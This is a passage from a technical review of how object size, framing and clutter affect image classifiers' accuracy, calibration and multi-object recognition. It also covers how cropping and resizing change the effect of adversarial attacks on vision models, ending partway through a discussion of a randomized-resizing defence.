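Zooming changes how much of the scene is visible as well as the size of the object. In *ImageNet-E*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) resized the object but kept the scene. They took 4,352 ImageNet photographs of animals, cut out the animal along its outline, filled the hole with background, and put the animal back at a chosen size. An image generator then blended the edges. The animal covered 10%, 8% or 5% of the frame, or was as large as would fit. In a 224 × 224 image, an animal at 5% covers about as many pixels as a 50 × 50 square.

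The table gives each network's accuracy on the original photographs and the number of points it lost after each edit.

| Network | Original accuracy | As large as possible | 10% of the frame | 8% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.69 | 2.71 | 7.25 | 10.51 | 21.26 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 81.96 | 4.87 | 9.62 | 13.94 | 25.51 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 92.85 | 3.03 | 8.00 | 11.57 | 23.28 |
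| ConvNeXt-B | 96.42 | 0.99 | 2.25 | 3.36 | 9.47 |
| CLIP, without further training | 80.01 | 3.33 | 12.67 | 15.77 | 25.31 |

Accuracy falls faster as the animal gets smaller. ResNet-50 loses 3.3 points when the animal shrinks from 10% to 8% of the frame, and another 10.8 from 8% to 5%, but it still classifies about 71% of the smallest animals correctly. ConvNeXt-B loses less than half as much at every size, so modern CNNs lose much less accuracy on small objects, though they still lose some.

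Some of the loss comes from the editing. ResNet-50 lost 1.97 points when Li and colleagues only added noise to the pictures and removed it with the generator. That check left out cutting out the animal and filling the hole, so the full loss from editing may be larger. When they enlarged the animal as far as it would go, ResNet-50 lost 2.71 points, little more than with the generator alone. It lost almost 11 points on the most enlarged ImageNet-CS pictures, where the crop removed surroundings and sometimes parts of the object. The pictures and degrees of enlargement differ, but the contrast suggests that cropping did more harm there than the larger apparent size.

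The edits change an animal's apparent size and its share of the frame together, so they cannot separate the effect of a poor response to small patterns from that of dilution by averaging. Moving the smallest animals to random places raised ResNet-50's loss from 21.3 to 26.5 points, which contradicts the toy model's assumption that position is irrelevant. Even with global average pooling, a network's output can therefore depend on where a small object is.

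Adversarial training, which protects against small pixel changes, made the network more sensitive to size. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 started almost 11 points lower and still lost more at each size. Networks trained on larger perturbations also lost more.

### Does confidence match accuracy at every size?

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence equals its chance of being right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins by confidence:

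ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) · |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

An ECE of 0 means that average confidence equals accuracy in every bin. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) uses two other measures that help distinguish confident errors from spread-out probabilities. Overconfidence is the average confidence of the wrong answers, and underconfidence is the average of 1 minus confidence for the right ones. Overconfidence should stay low if small objects only spread the probabilities out, but it should be high if the background determines the prediction.

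The clearest evidence concerns objects that have disappeared altogether. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (Krothapalli and Abbott, 2020) covered the objects in ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures with rectangles of the average colour. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 was right only 6.3% of the time, but its confidence averaged 30% overall and 27% when it was wrong. In the toy example with a neutral background, every class would have had 0.1%. The surroundings alone evidently lead to many unjustified answers, although the outline of the rectangle may also be a clue. The 27% average could reflect moderate confidence in most errors or near certainty in a minority of them.

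Krothapalli and Abbott then trained a network to match its confidence to the object's size. They set the target probability of the correct class to the share of the crop inside the object's box, so an object covering 30% of the crop had a target of 0.3. Ordinary training sets this target to 1, even when a random crop misses the object. With the objects covered, the new network's average confidence fell to 2%. On intact pictures, however, its accuracy was 64.8%, against 68.0% with ordinary targets, and its ECE was 0.186, against 0.088. A network can recognise a small object with near certainty, so forcing its confidence down to the object's share of the frame makes it underconfident. A version with a quarter of the adjustment reached 68.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.059, but ordinary label smoothing, which lowers every target by the same amount, had a slightly better ECE of 0.051.

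An overall ECE can hide errors that depend on object size. Suppose that, at 80% confidence, a network correctly classifies 65% of small objects and 95% of large ones. If the two groups are equally common, accuracy in that bin is 80% and the bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though the confidence is too high for small objects and too low for large ones. *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026), a study of network size, reports a related problem. Its smallest CNN had an ECE of only 0.013, mainly because its average confidence happened to match its average accuracy rather than because its confidence was reliable for individual pictures.

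Object-detection researchers have addressed the dependence on size directly. The survey *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021) describes a version of ECE that also groups detections by the object's position and size, because calibration varies with both. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) finds that such biases also make detection worse. These results do not transfer directly to classifiers, because a detector's confidence has to reflect whether both the box's position and the label are right.

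In *A Suite of Incremental Image Degradation Operators for Testing Image Classification Algorithms*, Swingler (2022) applied 14 kinds of damage, each in 30 steps, to 590 pictures that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, and tracked the correct label's probability and its rank among all 1,000 labels. Blurring removed detail without changing the object's apparent size or share of the frame, and four passes of a 5 × 5 blur were enough to cut ResNet-50's accuracy to about half. Averaged over all kinds of damage, the correct label's probability and rank both worsened as the damage increased. These measures do not show how the lost probability was distributed among the wrong labels. A correct label with a probability of 2% may be one of many weak candidates, or a single wrong label may have 95%.

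None of these classifier studies compares confidence with accuracy at a series of object sizes, and the FixRes experiments report only accuracy at each resolution. ImageNet-E would suit such a test because it shows the same animal in the same scene at several sizes. One could calculate the ECE and the average confidence of the wrong answers at each size. The results would show how much of ResNet-50's 21-point accuracy loss on the smallest animals comes from errors that could be flagged by their low confidence.

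## Which objects are overlooked in cluttered scenes

Softmax probabilities add up to 100%, so two objects in one picture compete for them. To see how, put two objects into the toy model behind the confidence curve. Object A covers 16 of the 49 positions in the last feature map and object B covers 9. Each has a local score of 30 for its own class, and all other scores are 0. The ratio of the two probabilities is then

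p(A) / p(B) = exp(z(A) − z(B)) = exp(30 · (16 − 9) / 49) ≈ 73

A covers less than twice as many positions as B but gets 73 times the probability.

| What the network receives | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B together | 93.5% | 1.3% |
| B without A | 0.08% | 19.8% |
| A and B, after zooming in on B | below 0.001% | above 99.99% |
| A and B, but nothing in the network responds to B | 94.7% | 0.005% |

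In the third row, zooming in doubles B's width and height. B then covers 36 positions and leaves at most 13 for A, which reverses the order. Resizing the whole picture would not reverse the order in the toy model.

B could also rank first without zooming if its local score were above 53. Local scores come from training, so the training labels can outweigh an object's size.

### Undetected or outscored

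In the first and last rows of the table, the user sees nearly the same answer, "A" with about 94% confidence. In the first row the network has detected B but scored A higher, while in the last row it has not detected B at all. B's rank distinguishes the two cases better than its probability, which is low in both. At 1.3%, B ranks second out of 1,000 classes, while at 0.005% it is level with the 998 classes that aren't in the picture.

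Real networks often rank other names for the same object just below their top prediction. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) examined images for which a network's top prediction was wrong but the ImageNet label was among its top five. For the more recent networks, the top prediction and the label referred to different objects in only about 20% of these cases. A second-place class is therefore good evidence of a second object only if it could not also be a name for the first.

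Covering A tests more directly whether the network had detected B. If it had, B should now move to the top, as in the second row of the table. The test can fail if A was a clue to B, as a monitor is to a keyboard. Zooming in on B gives weaker evidence about the original picture, because a network may recognise an enlarged object that it could not detect at the original size. A probe can show only that a layer contains information about B.

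### Counting the other objects

Each ImageNet picture has a single label, which does not identify the other objects in it. As Tsipras and colleagues explain, the dataset's builders searched the web for each class name, then asked annotators whether each picture contained that class and told them to ignore clutter. The label is therefore the class whose search found the picture, and it may not be the main object.

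Tsipras and colleagues took 10,000 validation images, ten from each class, and collected candidate labels from the top five predictions of ten networks. Annotators narrowed down the labels. If an image still had more than one plausible label, up to nine people marked every object in it and chose the main one. The team found objects from at least two classes in 2,156 images.

On pictures with more than one object, top-1 accuracy was about 10 points lower for every network tested. The gap almost disappeared when the label of any object in the picture counted as correct, so many of the apparent errors were correct names for another object. Clutter may still make recognition harder, because the looser measure accepts more answers when a picture contains more objects.

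Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the whole validation set to produce the ReaL labels. Six networks proposed labels, and five crowd workers judged each proposal. About 29% of the pictures they re-examined had several acceptable labels, because the picture showed several objects or because the labels were synonyms, such as "laptop" and "notebook".

Neither study is well suited to finding objects that every network misses, because networks proposed the labels. Beyer and colleagues also left 25,111 pictures out of the human check because all six networks agreed with the original label. Some of these pictures may contain a second object that scored lower in all six networks, but they would still count as having a single label. The team estimated that the six networks' proposals included 97% of the correct labels, but the experts who decided which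 labels were correct had also worked from a list of network proposals, though a longer one.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) describe in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* how they made ReImageNet, the relabelling that Guo used. Their trained annotators saw network suggestions too, but could draw a box around anything. They found several labels in 33.3% of pictures, against 14.9% for ReaL and 21.6% for the 10,000 pictures of Tsipras and colleagues. Part of the difference comes from the instructions. At first the annotators marked every object they could find, including some only a few dozen pixels across that they recognised from context alone. The team later limited the task to objects that stand out at first sight.

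The new labels support the earlier finding about accuracy. When any correct label counted, EfficientNetV2, a recent CNN, scored 88.8% on pictures with one label and 87.2% on pictures with several.

### Which of several objects a network names

Beyer and colleagues compared the networks with an imaginary classifier that picks at random from all the correct labels for a picture. If the original ImageNet label were also a random pick from the correct labels, no network could do better on average. The table shows the percentage of pictures for which each method gave the original label. Noisy Student is a large EfficientNet that was also trained on unlabelled pictures.

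| Original label | Other labels often present | Random correct label | VGG-16 | Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | monitor (87%), keyboard (78%) | 29.9 | 60.0 | 71.1 |
| Convertible | car wheel (40%), grille (17%) | 73.0 | 78.6 | 97.6 |
| Cucumber | zucchini (20%), bell pepper (9%) | 74.2 | 70.5 | 93.2 |
| Swing | chain (12%), sweatshirt (2%) | 87.5 | 72.0 | 100.0 |

Across 253 classes that often appear with others or have synonyms, the best networks clearly did better than random choice. Beyer and colleagues concluded that these networks had learned the biases of ImageNet's labelling. A simple tendency to name large objects could also explain the result. A search for "convertible" mostly returns pictures in which the car is large, so a network that always named the largest object would also do well on that class.

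Tsipras and colleagues have better evidence that networks learn labelling habits. In 650 of their 2,156 multi-object pictures, most annotators chose something other than the ImageNet label as the main object. The networks still predicted the ImageNet label much more often than they would have by picking one of the objects at random. In one example, the label is "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, although annotators consider the military uniform the main object. Military uniforms often appear in pickelhaube pictures, but pickelhaubes rarely appear in pictures labelled "military uniform". A network can therefore use the presence of both to predict "pickelhaube".

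Ordinary training rewards this guess. The training loss is −log p(label), and its slope with respect to each logit is

slope for the labelled class = p(labelled class) − 1

slope for any other class c = p(c)

During training, gradient descent raises the logit of the labelled class and lowers all the others, including that of an unlabelled object that is plainly visible. The more probability the network gives the unlabelled object, the more strongly training lowers its logit. In an invented example, 95 of every 100 training pictures containing both a pickelhaube and a military uniform are labelled "pickelhaube", and the other five are labelled "military uniform". If nothing else in the pictures predicts the label, the loss is lowest when the network gives "pickelhaube" 95% and "military uniform" 5%. The sizes of the objects change these ideal probabilities only if they help to predict the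 label.

### Training without the competition

One alternative is to replace softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, the sigmoid function:

p(c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z(c)))

In the toy model, with a constant of −5 (another invented value) added to each logit, A would get 99% and B would get 62%, with or without A present. A still ranks above B, so a program that outputs only the top class would still output A, while one that outputs every class above 50% would output both.

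Beyer and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with a sigmoid output for 270 passes over the data. Median accuracy over three runs rose from 76.9% to 77.8% on the original labels and from 82.9% to 83.9% on the ReaL labels. The gain is small, perhaps because the training labels still listed one class per picture. A sigmoid output stops classes from competing for probability, but training still treats an unlabelled object as absent and pushes its score down.

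*Re-labeling ImageNet* (2021) changed the training labels to account for pictures that show several objects, such as a photograph labelled "ox" that also shows a barn and a fence. A strong classifier produced label scores for each part of every training picture, and each random crop took its label from the combined scores for the area it covered. A crop of the barn could therefore be labelled "barn". ResNet-50 reached 78.9% accuracy, 1.4 points more than with the original labels. This accuracy measures agreement with a single label per picture, so it does not show how many additional objects the network could name.

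### Small objects and second objects

Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-X*, tried to link errors to particular features of pictures. An annotator compared each of the 50,000 validation pictures with three typical pictures of its class and ticked the differences from a list of 16. "Smaller" meant that the object filled only a small part of the scene, and "multiple objects" that at least one other prominent object was present. For each feature the team calculated

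error ratio = error rate on pictures with the feature / error rate on all pictures

ResNet-50's error rate on "multiple objects" images was about 2.03 times its usual rate of 24%, which would be nearly 50%. For SimCLR, a ResNet first trained on unlabelled images, the ratio was 1.22.

These figures rest on only 41 pictures. Annotators ticked "multiple objects" for 1,837 pictures, but the analysis counted only those where it was the main difference. If both networks got about a quarter of all pictures wrong, the difference between 2.03 and 1.22 would be about eight pictures. The original ImageNet labels were also less reliable on the kinds of picture the networks got wrong, so some of the errors may be correct names for the other object.

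"Smaller" was the main difference in 1,449 pictures, a much better sample. It was not listed among the features that most networks struggle with, which were subcategory, texture, shape, multiple objects, and objects blocking the view. However, training ResNet-50 with tighter random crops made it less robust to small objects. This fits the FixRes calculation that random crops make objects larger in training than in testing.

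ReImageNet's boxes make it possible to examine the effect of object size without competition from other objects. Volkov and colleagues cut out each of 96,051 boxes and classified it as a separate picture, in effect zooming in on each object. EfficientNetV2 recognised 79.6% of the largest objects in their pictures but only 63.7% of all objects. These figures imply that it recognised a little under half of the objects that weren't the largest. Many smaller objects would apparently go unrecognised even if no other object could outscore them. Some of those failures are due to the tight cropping, which removes context that the network relied on in training.

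Classifiers sometimes miss the largest object in a picture but recognise a smaller one. EfficientNetV2 did this in about 11% of pictures, and seven other models, including CLIP-like ones, did so at almost the same rate.

### Classes that tend to lose

Small objects are at a disadvantage twice over, since they cover fewer positions and may also have lower local scores.

Objects away from the centre may be cropped out before the image reaches the network. The standard central crop keeps only 51% of a 3:2 photograph. Objects that remain after the crop can still be harder to recognise because of their position, as the ImageNet-E test with randomly placed animals suggested.

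Accessories and parts have a different problem because they usually appear with an object that covers more positions, as a car wheel does on a car. According to the ReaL labels, "car wheel" was also correct for 40% of the convertible pictures. Yet Noisy Student predicted "convertible" for 97.6% of these pictures, so it predicted "car wheel" for at most 2.4%. Tsipras and colleagues found similar pairs, such as space bar and keyboard or suit and tie, and report that all their networks had low accuracy on some such classes.

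Size and labelling habits affect wheels in the same direction, so the convertible pictures can't be used to separate the two effects. The pickelhaube example makes this possible because the less prominent accessory is favoured over the more prominent one.

A classifier can also overlook an object because its class is rarely the label when a particular other object is present. Few classes are rare overall, since ImageNet has roughly 1,300 training pictures for each. "Military uniform" has plenty of training pictures, but the classifier still overlooks the uniform when a pickelhaube is in view.

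To separate the effects of object size and the labels, one would compare pictures that contain the same two classes at different relative sizes. Size would be the main cause if the network predicted the class of the larger object, and the labels would be the main cause if it predicted the same class regardless of size. ReImageNet has the bounding boxes needed for this comparison, although some pairs of classes may occur in too few pictures.

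### Pasting an elephant into a living room

Objects can also change each other's local scores, which the toy model leaves out. *The Elephant in the Room* (Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos, 2018) demonstrated such interference in object detectors. Because a detector can report many objects at once, competition for a single label can't fully explain why it misses an elephant.

Researchers cut objects out of photographs along their outlines, pasted them into other photographs and moved them across the scene in small steps. In a living room, a leading detector of the time missed a pasted elephant in several positions and labeled it a chair in another. The detector's results for other objects also changed, including some that the elephant did not touch. It no longer detected a cup and some books, and it labeled a chair as a couch.

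For 29 pictures, the team measured how often the pasted object disturbed the detection of the original objects. They matched boxes detected before pasting with boxes of the same class detected afterward, and counted a position of the pasted object as affected if the average overlap fell below 0.5, with missing or extra boxes lowering the average. They found that 20.6% of positions were affected. The figure fell to 6.7% when they excluded positions where the pasted object covered more than a fifth of any original box, and to 4.5% when they included only positions where it covered none of them. Most of the disturbance therefore came from hiding other objects, but some occurred without any overlap.

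Another test shows how surrounding pixels can change a label. YOLOv3, a fast detector, labeled a partly visible cat as a zebra. Blanking everything outside the cat's bounding box did not change the label, but also blanking the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat changed it to "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog". The cat's own pixels stayed the same throughout, so the surroundings must have changed the features the detector used to choose a label. Similar interference can occur in a classifier because its receptive fields overlap.

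Other causes are specific to detectors or to the pasting. Detectors discard boxes that overlap a more confident one, so losing one box can bring back another and change detections elsewhere. Pasted objects also have unnaturally sharp edges and can appear in unusual settings, such as an elephant in a living room. To make the combinations less unusual, the team also copied objects within the same photograph, but errors still occurred. In one case, the detector labeled a cow's foot near a television as a remote control.

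### Large objects in CLIP

CLIP matches a picture with a text description by turning each into a vector and picking the description whose vector is closest in direction to the picture's. Objects in the same picture can make one another harder to recognize. In a rough model, each object adds its own direction to the picture's vector in proportion to its area, and these directions are at right angles. If two objects have areas of 16 and 9, the picture's vector has a similarity of 0.87 to the larger object's direction and 0.49 to the smaller one's, where 1 means the same direction. With n objects of equal size, the similarity to each is 1/√n, which is 0.71 for two objects and 0.35 for eight.

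CLIP shows a similar pattern. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) reports that the more objects a picture contains, the further its vector lies from the vector of any one object's label. Beyond six to eight objects, the picture was about as far from those labels as random noise was.

In *CLIP Under the Microscope*, Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on ComCO, a set of pictures made for studying scenes with several objects. They found that the image encoder favours larger objects and the text encoder favours whichever object the description mentions first. ComCO covers 72 everyday objects, and they also used a second set of about 85,000 computer-generated pictures, each containing two to five simple shapes. These scenes weren't collected through web searches, so ImageNet's labelling habits cannot explain the preference for larger objects. CLIP's training captions still might, if caption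 writers mostly mention the largest thing in a picture.

*Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) suggests that training on web captions leads CLIP to encode the most noticeable object together with its surroundings. In one photograph, CLIP's activation map for "motorcycle" also covers the rider, while its map for "person" shows little activation. A few maps cannot establish this explanation, but if CLIP treats the rider as part of the motorcycle, the case is similar to that of a wheel on a convertible.

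CLIP's vector often contains some information about the overlooked objects. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) trained linear probes to read the properties of individual objects from the vectors of computer-drawn scenes. Accuracy fell from about 0.9 with two objects to about 0.6 with many, which was still well above chance. *GridCLIP* (2023) examined how CLIP ranked the categories present in photographs from LVIS, a detection dataset with about 1,200 categories. Very few of the categories present were in CLIP's top 10. The top 100 contained half of the categories present for a vision transformer, over 30% for the largest CNN, and less than 20% for the smaller CNNs, compared with about 8% for a random list of 100. CLIP therefore detects many of the objects it does not name but scores other categories higher, though the ranks are much weaker evidence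 of detection for the smaller CNNs.

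## How framing and small zooms change the effect of an attack

An object's surroundings also affect how easily an attacker can change a classifier's answer. In *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, Borji (2021) measured networks' accuracy with and without an attack, both on whole ObjectNet scenes and on only the labelled object, cropped to its bounding box.

### Whole scenes and cropped objects

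When Barbu and colleagues released ObjectNet in 2019, networks trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 points lower on it than on ImageNet. Borji suspected that clutter caused part of the drop. He drew boxes around the labelled objects in 18,574 pictures covering the 113 classes the two datasets share, and tested six CNNs from AlexNet to ResNet-152.

Every network was about 20 to 30 points more accurate on the boxes than on the whole pictures. For bananas, accuracy rose from 26.9% to 70.3%. Barbu and colleagues had published higher scores for the whole pictures, possibly because they processed them differently, and the gain over those scores is only 10 to 15 points. Borji estimated that a gap of at least 15 points between ObjectNet and ImageNet would remain even with cropping.

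For the attack, he applied untargeted FGSM to ten pictures from each class, 1,130 in all. The input resolution was 224 × 224 pixels in both conditions, so cropping to the box zoomed in on the object. The attacker computed the perturbation after the crop, on the exact image the network received. The table shows the percentage of pictures that each network still classified correctly.

| Network | Whole scene, ε = 2/255 | Object only, ε = 2/255 | Whole scene, ε = 8/255 | Object only, ε = 8/255 |
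|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 0.53 | 3.27 | 0.09 | 1.06 |
| Inception-v3 | 3.18 | 9.03 | 1.42 | 4.87 |
| ResNet-152 | 2.39 | 10.62 | 1.15 | 6.64 |

After cropping, there were 3 to 12 times as many correct answers, but the attack still succeeded on the great majority of pictures. The lowest figure, 0.09%, represents a single picture. FGSM takes only one step, so a stronger attack might have brought all the figures close to zero.

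The networks also classified more of the cropped objects correctly before the attack, so a fairer measure would be the share of initially correct answers that survive it, which the table doesn't give. For the higher starting accuracy to explain the whole difference for ResNet-152 at 2/255, accuracy before the attack would have to be 4.4 times as high on the objects as on the whole scenes. With a gain of at most 30 points, accuracy on the whole scenes would have to be below 9%. Taesiri and colleagues measured 36% for the smaller ResNet-50 on ObjectNet, so cropping probably did make ResNet-152's correct answers harder to overturn. The evidence is weaker for Inception-v3, where the ratio is only 2.8.

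### Does the background help the attacker?

Borji's explanation is that a whole scene contains more pixels that matter little to the network's decision, which gives the attacker more opportunity to mislead it. This explanation is unrelated to the effect of input dimension, because the attacker can change the same number of pixels in both conditions. It also assumes that pixels which contribute little to the right answer can still be made to support a wrong one.

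The toy model from the earlier sections, with a local score of 30 on the object, shows why. If the object covers a fraction a of the last feature map and the perturbation raises the local score of a wrong class by t, the right class leads by

30·a − t, if the perturbation works at every position

a·(30 − t), if it works only on the object

In the first case, an object covering 9 of the 49 positions loses its lead when t exceeds 5.5. Zooming in until the object covers 36 positions raises this threshold to 22. In the second case, the threshold is 30 whatever the object's size. Zooming in therefore protects the answer in this model only if the attacker can create false evidence in the background.

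Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, had tested whether perturbations do more harm on the object or on the background. They computed a perturbation for a whole ImageNet picture, then kept only the part inside the object's box or only the part outside it. With AlexNet, the part on the object lowered accuracy about as much as the whole perturbation did. The background part did much less harm, leaving accuracy about 40 points higher. This counts against Borji's explanation, though not decisively. The attack optimised the perturbation for the whole picture, so one designed for the background alone might do more harm. Objects also tend to be larger in ImageNet pictures than in cluttered scenes, which leaves less background to exploit.

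Borji raises another possible explanation, which is that the networks had learned from pictures of single objects and then had to classify scenes. That contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because Volkov and colleagues found that a third of ImageNet's validation pictures have several correct labels. To remove the mismatch, Borji trained and tested networks on the same kind of picture. He took 1,000 photographs of ten classes from COCO, a detection dataset, and fine-tuned three copies of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18. One copy received whole pictures, another only the box around the object, and the third the object cut out along its outline on a dark background. Without an attack, their accuracies were 66.9%, 78.0% and 80.3%, respectively.

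The network trained on outlined objects resisted FGSM and five-step PGD best, especially when the perturbations were large. It resisted them even better when Borji removed the perturbation from the background. It was also the most robust when he rescaled, rotated or shifted the test pictures.

These results favour Borji's explanation over the mismatch, because each network was trained and tested on the same kind of picture. The comparison between boxes and outlines is the most useful, because those two networks were almost equally accurate before the attack. But each network had only 700 training pictures and 300 test pictures, and all three were pretrained on ImageNet, so some mismatch may have remained. Deleting the background part of a perturbation also weakens the attack by itself. An attacker who expected the deletion would concentrate the perturbation on the object, and a real system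 would have to find the outline without human help.

### A perturbation fitted to one size

Borji's attacker knew how the picture would be cropped, but an attack may fail if the framing changes after the attacker has computed the perturbation. *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017), an article published by OpenAI, shows a cat photograph perturbed so that Inception-v3 classifies it as "desktop computer". Enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 is enough to make "tabby cat" more probable again.

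In an image 299 pixels wide, Inception-v3's usual input, such an enlargement moves the pixels at the edges outward by 0.3 of a pixel and leaves the centre where it was. A person would not notice the change, but it can weaken a fine-grained perturbation considerably. Suppose that a perturbation alternates between +ε and −ε from one pixel to the next. After a shift of 0.3 of a pixel, linear interpolation mixes 70% of one value with 30% of its neighbour:

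0.7·ε − 0.3·ε = 0.4·ε

The perturbation loses more than half its strength near the edges. Real perturbations are less regular. The cat is also only one example, so we can't tell from it how often such a tiny zoom undoes an attack.

Luo and colleagues tested much larger changes on ImageNet's validation pictures by zooming in on part of each one. They called this foveation, after the fovea, the small area of the retina used for seeing fine detail. They used two attacks, one of which searches for the smallest successful perturbation with L-BFGS, a general optimisation method, and concentrates its changes on the object. The other follows the sign of the gradient, as FGSM does, and uses the smallest step that works. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five.

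| Network | Attack | Whole picture, no attack | Whole picture, attacked | Attacked, then cropped to the object | Cropped to the object, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | L-BFGS | 78.41 | 0.48 | 78.04 | 81.92 |
| AlexNet | Gradient sign | 78.41 | 0.00 | 72.10 | 81.92 |
| GoogLeNet | L-BFGS | 87.36 | 1.04 | 83.13 | 89.39 |
| GoogLeNet | Gradient sign | 87.36 | 0.06 | 72.85 | 89.39 |
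| VGG | L-BFGS | 85.36 | 0.55 | 82.58 | 91.22 |
| VGG | Gradient sign | 85.36 | 0.07 | 68.56 | 91.22 |

Cropping restores most of the lost accuracy. Luo and colleagues compare the result with accuracy on whole, unattacked pictures, but the last column is a better standard because cropping raises accuracy even without an attack. By that standard, the gradient-sign attack still lowers VGG's accuracy by 23 points after the crop.

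These perturbations were also easy to undo, because each was only just large enough to work. With the gradient-sign perturbation fixed at 5.3 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, which is still hard to see, the three networks were right on 9% to 18% of the whole pictures and on 49% to 61% after cropping. Seen from the attacker's side, a gradient-sign perturbation had to be 5 to 6 times as large to survive the crop. (For L-BFGS, the paper's text gives a factor of about 5, but its table gives 14 to 26.)

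In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues computed the L-BFGS perturbation for the cropped object, which reduced accuracy to 2–3%. They then put the perturbed object back into its full picture, which made the object smaller and restored the clutter. Accuracy rose to 75–84%, so removing clutter cannot explain the recovery. Moving the crop slightly, without changing the object's size, had a similar result. The perturbation's effect therefore depends on its exact position relative to the network's grid as well as on its size.

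Their explanation starts from the observation that, close to the original picture, a network's score for a class changes almost linearly as the perturbation grows. If T stands for cropping and resizing, δ for the perturbation, and w for the weights of this local linear approximation, then

score of T(picture + δ) ≈ w·T(picture) + w·T(δ)

Training images include objects at many sizes and positions, so the first term, the picture's contribution, stays about the same after the crop. The second term, the perturbation's contribution, shrinks because training does not make the network respond consistently to a resized perturbation. Luo and colleagues measured the two terms separately and found that the crop changed the perturbation's contribution more than the picture's.

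### Reading one picture at three sizes

Zooming in on an object increases both its apparent size and its share of the frame, while resizing the whole picture leaves that share unchanged. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) resized whole pictures in a study of semantic segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. One of these networks, DeepLab v2, processes each picture at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size with the same weights and keeps the most confident prediction for each pixel.

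They attacked the network at one size and tested the perturbed pictures at the others. Their attack was an iterative form of FGSM that pushes the prediction for each pixel towards its least likely class, changing pixel values by up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. They measured success by intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. The table gives the IoU on attacked pictures as a percentage of the IoU on clean ones, so 100 means the attack had no effect.

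| Size at which the network reads the picture | Attack computed at 50% | Attack computed at 75% | Attack computed at 100% | Attack computed at all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.0 | 92.0 | 96.9 | 20.0 |
| 75% | 99.5 | 17.9 | 89.9 | 20.4 |
| 100% | 100.0 | 79.0 | 15.5 | 16.8 |
| All three combined | 99.6 | 90.2 | 91.9 | 21.5 |

An attack computed at one size almost destroys the segmentation at that size but does little damage at the others. The network's weights are the same at every size, so the change in size must be responsible. One-step FGSM perturbations transferred better between sizes than iterative ones. When computed at the 100% size, they left 62% of the IoU at the 75% size, while the iterative attack left 90%. Repeated steps apparently fit the perturbation more closely to the network's response at one size.

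The last column shows the effect of a perturbation computed against all three sizes at once. It is almost as damaging at each size as one made for that size alone. It also reduces the combined network's accuracy to 21.5%, so reading the picture at several sizes offers little protection from an attacker who takes all of them into account.

### Perturbations optimised over a range of sizes

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, turned this idea into a general method called expectation over transformation (EOT). An ordinary targeted attack maximises the probability of the target class for one fixed image. EOT maximises an average over random transformations t, such as resizing by a random factor:

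average over t of [ log p(target | t(perturbed picture)) − λ · distance between t(perturbed picture) and t(original picture) ]

The second part keeps the perturbation small, and λ sets its weight. The attacker measures the distance in a colour space where equal distances look roughly equally different to people. At each step, the attacker draws a few new random transformations, computes the gradient through each one, averages the gradients and changes the picture accordingly.

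Athalye and colleagues tried this on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with randomly chosen target classes. They resized each picture by factors from 0.9 to 1.4, rotated it by up to 22.5 degrees, shifted it, changed its brightness and added noise. Inception-v3 gave the target label for 96.4% of the transformed pictures on average, and the right label for 0.9%. Without the perturbation, it classified 70.0% correctly under the same transformations. The ordinary perturbation of the cat picture had failed at a resizing factor of 1.002.

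A perturbation must be larger to work at several sizes, and a rough calculation shows by how much. Suppose that the most effective direction of change at each of K sizes is at right angles to all the others. A perturbation that combines the K directions equally has 1/√K of its length along each one. To be as effective at every size as a perturbation made for a single size, it must be √K times as long in the l2 norm, or three times as long for nine sizes. The true increase should be smaller where neighbouring sizes have similar directions.

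Athalye and colleagues also found that a wider range of transformations generally required a larger perturbation. Some of their perturbations were visible, although a person could still identify the object. Their method doesn't guarantee that the attack will work under transformations outside the chosen range.

An attack can also work on a physical object, whose apparent size changes with its distance from the camera. Researchers optimised the surface pattern of a turtle model over simulated viewpoints, including camera distances that varied by a factor of 1.2, and 3D-printed the result. In 100 photographs taken from various viewpoints, Inception-v3 labelled the turtle "rifle" 82 times and recognised it as a turtle twice.

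According to the OpenAI article, Athalye could make the cat's perturbation work at every size he wanted while changing only the cat's pixels. Changing background pixels may make an attack easier, but he didn't need to change them in that picture.

### Why random resizing failed as a defence

Luo and colleagues had suggested that a defender could always use a different crop from the one the attacker expected. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, made the choice random. Their defence, which doesn't require retraining the network, resizes a 299-pixel picture to a random width and height between 299 and 330 pixels, then places it at a random position on a black canvas of 331 × 331 pixels. There are 12,528 possible combinations of size and position.

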